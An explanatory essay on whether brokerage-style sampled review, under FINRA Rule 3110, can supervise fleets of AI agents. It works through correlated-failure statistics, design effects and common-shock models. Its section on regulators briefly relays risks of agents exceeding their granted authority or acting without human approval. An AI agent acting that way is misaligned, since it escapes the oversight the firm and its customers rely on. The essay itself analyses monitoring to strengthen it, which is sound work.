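# Correlated errors and volume as limits on sampling-based oversight of AI agent fleets

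## How brokerages supervise by sample, and what an agent fleet is

In sampled review, a supervisor reads only part of what the supervised people do, chosen at random, by risk, or by a mix of the two. American brokerages depend on it because a large brokerage employs thousands of people, who send more messages and place more trades than any compliance department could review. Some of these firms have begun to hand work to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, and a single organisation can run thousands of agents at once. Sampled review was developed for supervising people, and whether it still works on thousands of copies of one program depends on whether its assumptions about people also hold for those copies.

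### Broker-dealers and Rule 3110

A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities, such as shares and bonds, for its customers (as a broker) or for itself (as a dealer). In the United States these firms answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that writes conduct rules for its member firms and disciplines those that break them. Most of the misconduct that concerns FINRA is of long-standing kinds. National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons* lists the usual subjects of internal investigations, including churning (trading a customer's account to generate commissions), unauthorised trading, improper loans from customers and "selling away", in which a broker sells investments without the firm's knowledge.

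FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires firms to look for such things. Every firm must maintain a supervisory system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law and FINRA's own rules. Because the standard is reasonable design, a broker's theft does not by itself prove that the firm supervised badly. The firm must write down its procedures, assign each registered broker to a particular supervisor, respond to every written complaint, and inspect the offices that supervise others at least once a year. Supervisors may not review their own work or report to the people they supervise, unless the firm's size or the supervisor's position (as its most senior executive, for example) makes that separation impossible. A registered supervisor, whom FINRA calls a principal, must review all of the firm's securities transactions and document the review in writing.

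Reviewing every transaction closely would overwhelm a large firm. Under paragraph .05 of the supplementary material to FINRA's rule, "A member is not required to conduct detailed reviews of each transaction" if it uses a reasonably designed, risk-based review system that lets it concentrate on "the areas that pose the greatest numbers and risks of violation". Paragraph .06 extends this approach to letters, emails and internal messages. Firms must always review messages on certain subjects, and they decide how much of the rest to read based on risk. If a firm lets correspondence go out unread, it must train its staff and check afterwards that they follow the procedures.

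FINRA's predecessor bodies once required firms to review all of their brokers' correspondence about soliciting or executing trades. They dropped the requirement in 1998 because the growth of email had made it hard to follow. FINRA's *Supervision of Electronic Communications* (Regulatory Notice 07-59, 2007) records the change and explains in some detail how a firm might review messages selectively instead. The current Rule 3110, which took effect on 1 December 2014, keeps several points of the 2007 guidance almost word for word, including the warning that merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it.

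### How risk-based review works

Supervisors read every item in some categories. One is customer complaints, which firms must identify and report to FINRA. The rules in force in 2007 also required firms to get prior written approval for every order error and every change of account designation, and a principal's approval before sending certain communications to the public.

For the rest, a firm can search for keywords from a list, which FINRA calls a lexicon. The lexicon should cover industry jargon and any foreign languages the firm's business calls for, and the firm should keep it confidential and update it regularly. The software should be able to skip standard disclaimers, because otherwise a footer containing the word "guarantee" would flag every email the firm sends. Reviewers need not read every flagged message, as long as the firm records why it skipped the others.

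The firm selects the rest at random, reading some percentage of everything. FINRA sets no minimum, so the amount only has to be reasonable given the firm's size, business, customers and staff. The percentage can vary by branch and by person, and a broker with a disciplinary history may warrant a higher one.

Firms benefit from combining these methods because each misses things. In 2007, keyword software could not read image files or encrypted or password-protected attachments, and brokers could evade it by avoiding the words it searched for. A random sample does not have these gaps, provided that it is really random. *FINRA Fine for Raymond James a Timely Reminder*, by Behavox, a vendor with an interest in the subject, reports that brokers at Raymond James chose which of their own emails their branch managers would review. However many of these emails the managers read, they learned only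 about the ones that brokers were willing to show them.

FINRA leaves timing largely to the firm as well. Firms should set reasonable deadlines for review and consider how much less useful a review becomes with time. A firm with mostly retail customers may therefore need to review more often than one that serves only institutions. A principal may delegate the review to unregistered staff but remains responsible for it.

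### Three jobs for a sample

No single sampling percentage would suit every firm or purpose. A supervisor might sample to estimate how common a fault is, to find individual cases of it, or to deter it.

The population is everything the supervisor wants to know about, say the million messages a firm's brokers send in a month. A random sample is a part of the population chosen by chance alone, so that every message has a known probability of selection. In the simplest version, that probability is the same for every message. The failure rate is the share of actions, or of the people or agents who take them, that break a rule or cause harm in a stated period.

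Suppose 10,000 of the million messages break a rule, a failure rate of 1%. A reviewer who does not know this draws 1,000 messages at random and finds 10 bad ones. The standard error of a rate *p* estimated from *n* messages is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here about 0.3 percentage points, so the reviewer can be fairly confident that the true rate is within about 0.6 points of 1%. The size of the population hardly affects this precision, so 1,000 messages drawn at random from a hundred million would give about as good an estimate.

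The same sample is a poor way to find offenders, because it turned up 10 bad messages and missed 9,990. Random reading catches people mainly when they persist. If a firm reads a random 1% of every broker's messages, it has a 1% chance of catching a broker who sends one bad message and a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of catching a broker who sends a hundred. To catch more, the firm has to target its reading, which is why it uses the keywords and reads a higher percentage of messages from brokers with a record. But messages that software selected for looking suspicious will contain a much higher share of violations than the mail as a whole, so a firm that wants to know its failure rate has to correct for how it chose them or keep a random portion separate.

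Reviewing a sample of messages can deter misconduct even if the supervisor finds nothing. A broker who knows that a supervisor may read any message, but not which ones, has to weigh the gain from cheating against the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. If the broker could lose their career, a small chance may be enough to deter them. FINRA's advice to tell employees about the disciplinary consequences and keep the keyword list secret is consistent with this reasoning. But deterrence only works on someone who knows about the checks and cares about the penalty. A copy of a program has no licence or bonus to lose, and it is unclear what would take their place.

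The remaining term is independence. Two failures are independent when knowing that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. If two brokers each have a 1% chance of breaking a rule on a given day, independently, both will break one on about one day in 10,000. If their lapses come only from following the same bad instruction from head office, both will break one on about one day in 100. Independence is a property of the failures and doesn't depend on how the reviewer draws the sample. A random sample of last month's messages gives a fair estimate of last month's failure rate whether or not the failures had a common cause. A common cause becomes a problem when the supervisor reasons from last month to next month, or from a few reviewed brokers to the many unreviewed ones.

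### Agents, and fleets of them

FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its oversight report for 2026, defines AI agents as systems or programs that can autonomously perform and complete tasks on behalf of a user. They plan, make decisions and act towards a goal without predefined rules. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue the text it receives. Ordinary software gives the model a task and a list of tools (search the customer database, send an email, place an order), and the model replies with the name of the tool to use next. The software runs that tool, adds the result to the text and sends the whole record back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

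An agent fleet is a large number of such agents that one organisation runs at the same time, usually on one model with similar instructions and tools. The model is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, and the same weights can serve many tasks at once. The organisation can therefore add an agent by doing little more than opening another session, without recruiting or training anyone. Dispatching software takes a task from a queue, puts the organisation's standing instructions at the top of a new record, attaches the tools and starts the loop.

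The copies do not behave identically, because each has its own task and its own record of steps so far, and the model usually picks its words with some randomness. They share nearly everything else. When the organisation edits the standing instructions or moves to a new version of the model, it changes every agent it starts from then on. Agents may also share credentials. If a thousand of them log in to a trading system through the same account, the system's log records all their activity under one user, and a reviewer needs the fleet's own records to tell which agent did what.

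Guidance written for people is awkward to apply to an agent fleet. FINRA suggests reading more of a broker's mail if that broker has a disciplinary history, but a thousand copies of one model share a single history in the respect that matters most. Rule 3110 requires the firm to assign each registered person to a supervisor, and it is not obvious whether the corresponding unit in a fleet would be the session, the set of instructions, or the version of the model.

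### Regulators on agents

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, lists several risks of agents that bear directly on review. Agents may act without human validation and approval, exceed the authority that the user gave them or meant to give them, or reason through so many steps that nobody can easily trace or explain the outcome. The report also lists misuse of sensitive data, thin knowledge of the industry, and badly designed reward functions, which are the scores developers use to train a system. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a human in the loop, how to track actions and decisions, and how to restrict what the agent can do. For generative AI in general, it suggests storing prompts and outputs and tracking which version of a model the firm used and when. Version records would be very useful in a fleet,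 where one faulty version reaches every agent.

In January 2026, Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, went a little further in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, writing that agents may lack "the transparency and predictability that traditional supervisory and governance practices assume". He described firms as moving from discussion to early deployment, with agents that talk to customers, write software, detect fraud, watch trading for manipulation, run back-office processes and execute trades. The post creates no new requirements, and FINRA does not discuss the case of thousands of agents on one model in either the post or the oversight report.

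In July, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) asked for comment on a rewrite of its rule on communications with the public, which currently requires a principal to approve most retail communications before use. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Seeks Comment on Making Communication Rules Principles-Based* reports FINRA's reasoning that firms struggle to approve each item first when social media moves quickly and AI produces content in bulk. The proposal would let each firm decide, based on risk, which communications need approval in advance. But Corso (2026), in *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications*, reported that a coalition of state regulators had urged FINRA to monitor brokerages' use of AI and social media more closely.

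IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports that FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a Bloomberg conference in New York that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", though he expected human accountability to matter more as firms adopt agents. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator that oversees FINRA, released its 2027 examination priorities on 23 October 2026. Its examiners will assess whether firms' use of AI fits their existing supervisory frameworks, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*.

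People still disagree about how closely an agent resembles an employee. *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, by five lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton (Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues), proposes adapting employee supervision to agents. Technical permissions and approval gates would back up written instructions, and agents that overstep would be retrained, suspended or decommissioned. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international standard-setting body, dropped its earlier advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees" from its final guidance in October. The board stresses that agents reason differently from people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways, and it wants firms to specify, by risk, when an agent must get human approval. The lawyers' controls may suit a single agent well, but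 the board's view is better for sampling, because a firm that counts each copy as a separate employee will overlook what the copies have in common.

### What sampled review takes for granted

None of these bodies has told firms what share of a fleet's activity to read. Rule 3110 requires a reasonable share, and what is reasonable for brokers depends on conditions that brokerages have mostly been able to rely on.

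One assumption behind sampling is that failures are mostly separate. When a reviewer catches a broker churning an account, the reviewer naturally looks harder at that broker, and a clean sample from the other brokers is reassuring about colleagues whose mail nobody opened. Both inferences depend on brokers being different people with their own habits and temptations.

Sampled review also depends on activity growing no faster than the capacity to review it. Email outgrew that capacity, and in 1998 firms were allowed to read a smaller share, much as FINRA now proposes for retail communications. This works as long as reviewers have time to read the items that matter. A firm that hires a broker takes on a salary and can budget for supervision alongside it, but another agent costs only computing time and can start work in seconds.

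The remaining assumption is that problems can wait until a supervisor reviews the messages. A supervisor who reads Monday's emails on Thursday and finds an unauthorised trade can often still reverse it or compensate the customer, and can stop the broker from doing it again. An agent that repeats an error every few seconds, or sends an irreversible payment, may have done all its damage by Monday afternoon.

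## How independent broker misconduct is

Brokers at the same firm share managers, pay schemes and customers, so their failures are probably not wholly independent. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) groups the main causes of misconduct among financial advisers into individual characteristics, co-workers and the firm. If individual character explained everything, and firms hired without regard to it, one broker's offence would not help predict a colleague's. Co-workers and firms can make offences cluster, and the American industry keeps unusually good records for measuring how much they do.

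### The records of 1.2 million advisers

FINRA's public database, BrokerCheck, lists the employment and disciplinary histories of the people FINRA registers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses it to study every financial adviser registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015, about 1.2 million people. The paper uses "financial adviser" to cover all brokers. FINRA sorts advisers' required disclosures into 23 categories, and the study counts six of them as misconduct: customer disputes that ended in a settlement, customer disputes that ended in an award, final regulatory, criminal and civil actions, and departures from a job after allegations. It excludes personal bankruptcies and complaints that were pending or denied.

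By this measure, 7.28% of advisers had a misconduct record at some point in their career, and 0.60% acquired a new one each year, or about six in every 1,000. The median settlement was $40,000 and the mean about $550,000, so few of these cases were clerical slips.

A small group of people accounts for much of the misconduct. Egan and colleagues report in their abstract that roughly a third of offenders offended more than once, and they put the share at 27% among currently registered advisers. If misconduct occurred at random at a rate of 0.60% a year, only about 2% of offenders would have offended again during the average of 3.6 further years covered by the study. Prior offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Comparing them with colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year narrows the gap only from 2.4 to 1.9 percentage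 points, so it has more to do with the person than with the employer.

An adviser's risk of another misconduct disclosure falls slowly. It was 11% in the year after a disclosure, about 4% in the fifth year, and still 1.5% in the ninth. A single offence can produce complaints in successive years, which may inflate the early figures but hardly the late ones. Malpractice cases against American physicians arise at a similar yearly rate to adviser misconduct, roughly 1%, but more than half of physicians eventually face one, while only about 8% of currently registered advisers have a misconduct record.

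Repeat offending is a form of dependence between a broker's past and future misconduct. It doesn't make different brokers offend together, and it helps a supervisor decide whose mail to read.

### How much firms differ

Large firms differ a good deal in the share of their advisers who have a misconduct record. Among the 100 firms with at least 1,000 advisers, the highest share in 2015 was 19.6%, at Oppenheimer & Co. The share was 10.1% at the firm ranked twentieth and about 2.8% at USAA Financial Advisors. The differences also persist. If a firm's rate of new misconduct was one percentage point higher than another's in one year, it was about a third of a point higher the next.

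The intra-class correlation, written ρ, turns such differences into a measure of how alike outcomes are within a group. It usually lies between 0 and 1. At 0, two advisers at one firm are no more alike than two advisers picked from the whole industry, and at 1 either everybody at a firm has a record or nobody does. For a yes-or-no outcome with an average rate *p*, and firm rates that vary around it with standard deviation σ,

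ρ = σ² / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

ρ is the share of the outcome's total variance that comes from differences between firms. Suppose that firms' misconduct rates vary around 7% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Then ρ is 0.0016 / 0.0651, or about 0.025.

The standard deviation of 4 percentage points is an assumption, though a reasonable one for large firms. If their rates followed a bell curve around 7% with that spread, a fifth of them would be above 10.4%, which is close to the 10.1% rate at the firm ranked twentieth of the hundred. A ρ of 0.025 is small. Learning that one adviser has a record raises the probability that a randomly chosen colleague at the same firm has one from 7% to *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), or about 9.3%.

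Egan and colleagues also report that misconduct rates have a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across all firms, which would put ρ above 0.3. But chance alone produces much of that spread, because the median firm in their data has ten advisers and a single offender there moves the rate by ten points. Advisers at some small firms may really be this alike, since Egan and colleagues argue that certain firms "specialize" in misconduct and depend on unsophisticated customers. The lower figure suits the large brokerages, which are the firms with too much activity to read in full.

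Even a ρ of 0.025 probably overstates the correlation a supervisor at a large firm faces in a given year, because a career record includes offences at earlier employers. Nearly half of advisers leave their firm in the year after misconduct, and 44% of those who leave find another job in the industry within a year, typically at a firm that already employs more offenders. A firm can therefore have a high rate because it hired people with records, even if its advisers did not influence one another. If yearly rates varied between firms in the same proportion as career rates, their standard deviation would be about 0.34 percentage points around a mean of 0.60%, and ρ would be about 0.002. Small values of ρ can still matter in large groups, through what statisticians call the design effect.

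### Whether co-workers spread misconduct

Offenders gather at the same firms, but it is hard to tell why. Colleagues might influence each other, similar people might choose to work together, or the firm's pay and supervision might affect them all. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) isolated the influence of co-workers by studying mergers, which give advisers new colleagues they did not choose.

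Firms choose their merger partners, perhaps for reasons connected with misconduct, but that choice applies to the whole firm, while an adviser's new colleagues depend on the branch. Suppose a firm with offices in Atlanta and Boston buys another with offices in the same two cities, and the only advisers with a history of misconduct are at the target's Atlanta office. After the merger, the buyer's Atlanta advisers share an office with offenders, and its Boston advisers do not. Both groups work for the same firm before and after the merger, so if the Atlanta group then misbehaves more, neither the firm's general policies nor the decision to merge can explain the difference.

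The study makes this comparison within each firm in each merger. It also measures the newcomers' misconduct before the merger and the existing advisers' misconduct after it, so the existing advisers' misconduct can't have influenced the newcomers'. An adviser whose new co-workers had a history of misconduct was 37% more likely to commit misconduct.

An earlier version, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015), puts the effect at 38%, based on 483 mergers from 1999 to 2011. In the three years after a merger, 1.80% of advisers committed what that version called fraud, mostly offences such as unsuitable recommendations and unauthorised trading. Among advisers with clean records who came from branches with below-average rates, 1.51% offended after joining colleagues with a low rate and 2.42% after joining colleagues with a high rate.

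None of 5,000 random reassignments of advisers to other branches of the merged firm produced an effect as large as the real one. Leaving supervisors out of the sample barely changed the estimate, which counts against the idea that advisers were responding to a lax or dishonest boss. The design still assumes that firms do not pick merger partners for the misconduct of particular branches, which seems safe for most mergers.

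So misconduct does spread between colleagues, but it adds very little correlation. If advisers were split equally between the 1.51% and 2.42% rates, which would maximize the gap's effect, the gap would produce a ρ of about 0.001. The 37% rise starts from a low rate, and more than 97% of the clean advisers who joined high-rate colleagues had no recorded offence in the next three years.

### When a whole firm breaks the same rule

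Unlike churning an account, which takes a decision to cheat a customer, some breaches need only a convenient habit and a rule that nobody enforces, and these can spread through a whole firm. In December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced the first in a series of "off-channel" cases, about business messages sent outside a firm's recorded systems. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021), employees of the bank's broker-dealer often discussed securities business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020. The firm kept none of these messages, although the law required it to. It admitted that the failures were firm-wide, that staff did not hide the practice from one another, and that managing directors and other senior supervisors took part.

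JPMorgan's fines totaled $200 million after the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, added its own penalty, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan bosses addicted to WhatsApp fuel $200 million in fines*. The SEC also opened investigations into record-keeping at other financial firms.

Sampling approved channels could not have found these messages. Even a reviewer who read every archived email at the firm would have missed them, because the WhatsApp messages never reached the archive. At most, the reviewer could have noticed a gap, such as a busy trader who hardly ever wrote to anyone. The supervisors best placed to notice it were using the same apps, so their failures were not independent of the ones they were supposed to catch.

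ρ could be far higher for this sort of breach than for theft or churning. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 80% of staff use unapproved apps at half of all firms and 10% do at the other half. The average is then 45%, the standard deviation between firms is 35 points, and ρ is about 0.5, which is about twenty times the estimate for misconduct records. Because ρ depends on what causes a failure, no single value applies to all broker failures.

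Some common causes involve no misconduct by brokers. The SEC penalised JPMorgan after it inadvertently deleted millions of archived emails through a single fault, which Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Penalizes JPMorgan for Deleting Electronic Communications* connects with a vendor's error. A market downturn can also raise misconduct disclosures across the whole industry. Egan and colleagues found that they rose after the financial crisis, presumably in part because customers who lose money look harder at what their adviser sold them.

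### What the records leave out

The studies of advisers count only detected misconduct that led to a settlement, a judgment or some other formal outcome. The true rates are therefore probably higher, as Egan and colleagues acknowledge. The estimate of ρ could be too high or too low as a result.

If some firms are better at catching offenders, or have customers who complain more readily, records will cluster by firm even where behaviour does not, and the estimate will be too high. Egan and colleagues found that firms serving retail customers had more advisers with misconduct records whether a customer, the firm or a regulator started the proceedings, so customers' readiness to complain can't be the whole explanation. Dimmock and colleagues point out that advisers may also learn from co-workers how to avoid detection, in which case some of the contagion would go unrecorded and lower the estimate.

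The off-channel cases show a larger gap. JPMorgan's staff used unapproved apps for nearly three years, but the SEC charged the firm, so an individual adviser's record would show nothing unless somebody also took action against that adviser. The estimate of 0.025 therefore rests on offences that brokers mostly commit individually, and may miss much of the misconduct they commit together.

The premise of independence holds fairly well for those individual offences at a large brokerage. A supervisor who catches a broker churning has strong reason to examine that broker's other accounts, some reason to look at the rest of the branch, and little reason to suspect the whole firm. But if the supervisor finds a broker doing business over WhatsApp because colleagues do, most of the firm is probably doing it too, perhaps including the other supervisors.

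## What correlation does to conclusions drawn from a sample

A supervisor can still use a random sample to estimate last week's failure rate when failures are correlated. But however large the sample is, the supervisor may learn very little from it about next week's rate or the chance that the whole fleet will fail at once.

### Last week's failure rate

Suppose a fleet took a million actions last week and 70,000 of them broke a rule, a failure rate of 7%. A reviewer draws 400 actions at random from the complete log and finds about 28 violations. The standard error is √(0.07 × 0.93 / 400), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the reviewer can be fairly confident that the estimate is within 2.6 points of the true rate.

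This calculation doesn't depend on how the 70,000 violations came about. Thousands of agents may each have slipped occasionally, or one bad instruction on Wednesday afternoon may have caused every violation within an hour. By the time the reviewer draws the sample, each action in the log either broke a rule or did not, so only the choice of the 400 actions is random. Because every action is equally likely to be chosen, 7% of the sample will be violations on average, and correlation between the failures doesn't affect the standard error.

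Statisticians call this design-based inference, because the probabilities come from the design of the sample. In model-based inference, they come from a model of the process that produced the data, which could have produced different data. In *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, Brus illustrates the difference by asking students whether two measurements of soil carbon, taken 20 centimetres apart, are correlated. Most students say yes, but Brus replies that nobody can tell, because a correlation requires two series of numbers and there are only two numbers.

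Whether two sampled values are correlated depends on how the pairs are generated. Brus took a single simulated map, on which nearby values were similar, and drew two random points from it 1,000 times. The pairs of values showed no correlation. Brus then fixed two points 10 metres apart and generated 1,000 new maps from the same model, and the values at those points were correlated. A reviewer who randomly samples a finished week of agent work is in the first situation, because the week's work is already fixed and only the selection is random.

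Brus wrote this to correct textbooks and papers that treat independent data as a condition of simple random sampling. De Gruijter and ter Braak made a similar argument in 1992 in *Design-based versus model-based sampling strategies*. They showed that simple random sampling needed fewer observations than another researcher's model-based method for surveying geological sites. Some spatial statisticians still dispute parts of this criticism. But the formula for the standard error follows from the random draw alone, so any reviewer with a complete log and a random number generator can use it.

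If the sample isn't drawn at random, correlation can mislead the reviewer even about last week. If the bad instruction went out on Wednesday, a reviewer who read only the first 400 actions from Monday morning would find no violations.

### Reading whole sessions

A single action is often hard to judge by itself. A payment may look correct until the reviewer learns that the customer asked for something else forty steps earlier. So a reviewer may pick sessions at random and read each one in full. If the actions in a session tend to succeed or fail together, the reviewer learns less from them than from the same number of actions drawn at random across sessions.

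To find out how much less, suppose the reviewer reads *k* sessions of *m* actions each, or *n* = *km* actions altogether. Score each action 1 if it broke a rule and 0 if it did not. Each score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the failure rate. Two scores from the same session have covariance ρ*p*(1 − *p*), where ρ is the intra-class correlation and the session is the group. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. A session has *m* scores and *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of its total is

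*m* *p*(1 − *p*) [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

If the reviewer picks the sessions independently, the variance of the total for all of them is *k* times as large. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the estimated failure rate:

[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*] × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The first bracket is the variance from *n* actions drawn one at a time. The factor 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ measures how much grouping inflates the variance. It is called the design effect, a term the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision.

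Suppose the reviewer reads 100 sessions of 100 actions each, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so the 10,000 actions give about as much information as 1,680 independent ones. At a failure rate of 7%, the standard error is 0.62 percentage points, compared with 0.26 if the actions were independent.

The reviewer can recover most of the loss by spreading the reading across more sessions. Reading 50 actions from each of 200 sessions gives an effective sample size of about 2,900, and reading one action from each of 10,000 sessions gives the full 10,000. Reading further into the same 100 sessions barely helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed *k*/ρ, or 2,000, however long the sessions are. But with fewer actions from each session, the reviewer loses context, or has to read much of a session anyway to judge one action in it.

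The design effect also explains why a small ρ can matter among brokers. For career misconduct records at large firms, ρ was estimated at 0.025, which implies little similarity between any two colleagues. But if a regulator estimated the industry-wide rate by checking all 1,000 advisers at each of ten large firms, the design effect would be about 26. The 10,000 advisers would give an estimate only about as precise as 385 chosen individually from across the industry. Even with the yearly estimate of ρ, 0.002, they would be equivalent to only about 3,300.

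### Next week's failure rate

Supervisors also read last week's activity to decide whether to let the agents continue. They are using one week to judge the process that produced it, and that process could have produced a better or worse week. Correlation matters for this judgment even if the sample is perfectly random.

Suppose the fleet's failure rate changes from week to week, as customers, markets and tasks change, around a long-run average *p* with standard deviation σ. All the actions in one week share that week's conditions. Any two of them therefore have a correlation of ρ = σ² / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is the formula used earlier for brokerages, with weeks in place of firms. A sample of *n* actions from one week is then a single group of size *n*. As evidence about the long-run rate, its effective sample size is

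*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Brus also gives this formula and explains that it is correct for the average of an underlying process but wrong for the average of a particular population. As *n* grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Actions read in one week | ρ = 0.002 | ρ = 0.025 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 29 | 17 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 334 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
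| 10,000 | 476 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 40 | 20 | 2 |

If ρ is 0.05, a reviewer who reads 100 actions has the equivalent of 17 independent ones, and a reviewer who reads a million has the equivalent of 20. The 0.05 is only an illustration, but any positive ρ limits the number of independent actions a sample can be equivalent to, however large the sample.

The ceiling exists because a reviewer can't tell how typical a week was by reading more of it. With a long-run failure rate of 7% and a ρ of 0.05, σ is 5.7 percentage points. A reviewer who read every action would know last week's rate exactly, but not whether the week was better or worse than usual. Next week's rate is harder to predict than the long-run average because next week will have its own conditions. If the weeks are independent, the difference between two weeks' rates has a standard deviation of √2 × 5.7, or about 8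 points.

A reviewer can get past the ceiling only by sampling more weeks. A year of weekly samples is worth up to 52 × 20, or 1,040, independent actions. But those samples take a full year to collect, and if the firm changes the model or the standing instructions in June, the samples from January to May describe only the fleet as it was before the change.

Decision theorists found the same limit when they studied how many experts to consult. Clemen and Winkler (1985) modelled sources with correlated errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and showed that they provide as much information as a smaller number of independent sources. They described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, restates their formula for equally correlated experts, which is the formula above with experts in place of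 actions.

They also collect measurements of how strongly experts' judgements correlate, which range from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and from 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In another study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. By the formula, the thirteen were worth about 1.6 independent forecasters, and a thousand forecasters with the same average correlation would have been worth about 1.7. These numbers are rough because Clemen and Winkler's model concerns correlated errors, but good forecasters also agree when they are right.

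### Common shocks

A common shock is a single event, such as a model update or a misleading input, that raises the failure rate of the whole fleet at once. A simple model of it needs three numbers. On any day, a shock occurs with probability *q*. On an ordinary day each agent fails with probability *b*, and on a day with a shock each fails with a higher probability *a*. Apart from the shock, the agents fail independently. The average failure rate is *p* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, and the correlation between two agents on the same day is

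ρ = *q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose 0.5% of agents fail on ordinary days, but on 1% of days a shock makes 30% of them fail. The average failure rate is about 0.8%, and the correlation ρ between agents' failures on the same day is about 0.11. A sample from one day, however large, then gives no more information about the average failure rate than about nine independent agents would.

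A firm that has never had a shock can't calculate this from its own records. They include none of the days on which the agents fail together, so the failure rate in them barely moves and the firm's estimate of ρ will be close to zero. The firm will then treat its samples as almost fully independent.

Two hypothetical fleets each have 10,000 agents, and each agent fails on 1% of days on average. In the scattered fleet, agents fail independently, so about 100 fail on any given day. In the all-or-nothing fleet, all the agents fail together on about one day in a hundred, and none fail on the other days. At the end of each day, a reviewer checks 100 random agents from each fleet.

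| | Scattered fleet | All-or-nothing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Agents failing on a typical day | about 100 | 0 |
| Agents failing on the worst 1% of days | about 123 or more | 10,000 |
| Chance that one day's sample contains no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that 30 days of samples contain no failures | less than one in a trillion | 74% |
| Chance that 100 days of samples contain no failures | practically zero | 37% |

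After 30 days, the reviewer has checked 3,000 records from each fleet. In the scattered fleet, about 30 are failures, and the reviewer correctly estimates a failure rate of about 1%, with a standard error of 0.18 percentage points. In the all-or-nothing fleet, the reviewer has most likely found no failures. A reviewer who treated those 3,000 clean records as independent would conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 0.1%, when it is actually 1%, and would judge this fleet safer than the scattered one.

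On each clean day, the reviewer correctly estimated that day's failure rate at zero. The mistake is to count the 3,000 records as 3,000 pieces of evidence about the future. The all-or-nothing fleet provides only one piece of evidence per day, or 30 in total.

The two fleets also require different repair capacity, even though their averages are equal. A team that can repair 150 failures a day would keep up with the scattered fleet, but it would need 67 days to clear the backlog from one bad day in the all-or-nothing fleet.

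A long clean record is less reassuring than it looks, for the same reason. Suppose a firm has gone 52 weeks without a shock, and any shock would have shown up in that week's sample. If the weekly chance of a shock is *q*, the probability of 52 clean weeks is (1 − *q*)⁵². This falls below 5% once *q* exceeds 5.6%, so with 95% confidence the firm can rule out only a weekly chance above about 6%. A weekly chance of 5% is still possible, and would mean two or three shocks a year on average.

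The bound is the same whether the firm read a hundred actions each week or a million. The firm needs 299 clean weeks, or nearly six years, to bring the bound down to 1%, and more than 57 years to bring it down to 0.1%. A firm that had exactly one shock during the year knows little more, since a 90% confidence interval for the weekly chance of a shock would run from 0.1% to 9%, or from about one shock in twenty years to one every eleven weeks.

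### Why a fleet-wide failure can be easy to catch

A defender of sampling could reply that a fleet-wide failure is the easiest kind to find. Suppose a shock makes 30% of actions fail. A reviewer who reads 20 random actions will miss it only if all 20 come from the unaffected 70%, which has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%. The reviewer therefore has a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one failure. If failures occurred independently at a rate of 1%, that chance would be only 18%.

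The reviewer would also have good evidence of a fleet-wide fault. About six of the 20 actions would be failures, and a fleet that normally fails 1% of the time would produce six or more by chance in fewer than one in ten million samples. Repair may also be easier, because reversing a faulty update could correct every agent at once, whereas a hundred brokers who had each broken a different rule would need a hundred investigations.

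This reply is right about many common shocks, and it is a good reason to keep drawing small random samples even when a fleet's record is clean. But it holds only if the failure is widespread in the records the reviewer samples, the reviewer can recognise it, and the damage can still be repaired when the reviewer finds it.

Correlated failures can be rare enough for a random sample to miss. A shared trigger, such as an invoice in an unusual format, might affect only 0.1% of actions. In a fleet that takes a million actions a day, that is a thousand failures a day. A random sample of 20 actions would have only a 2% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 1,000 would have a 63% chance.

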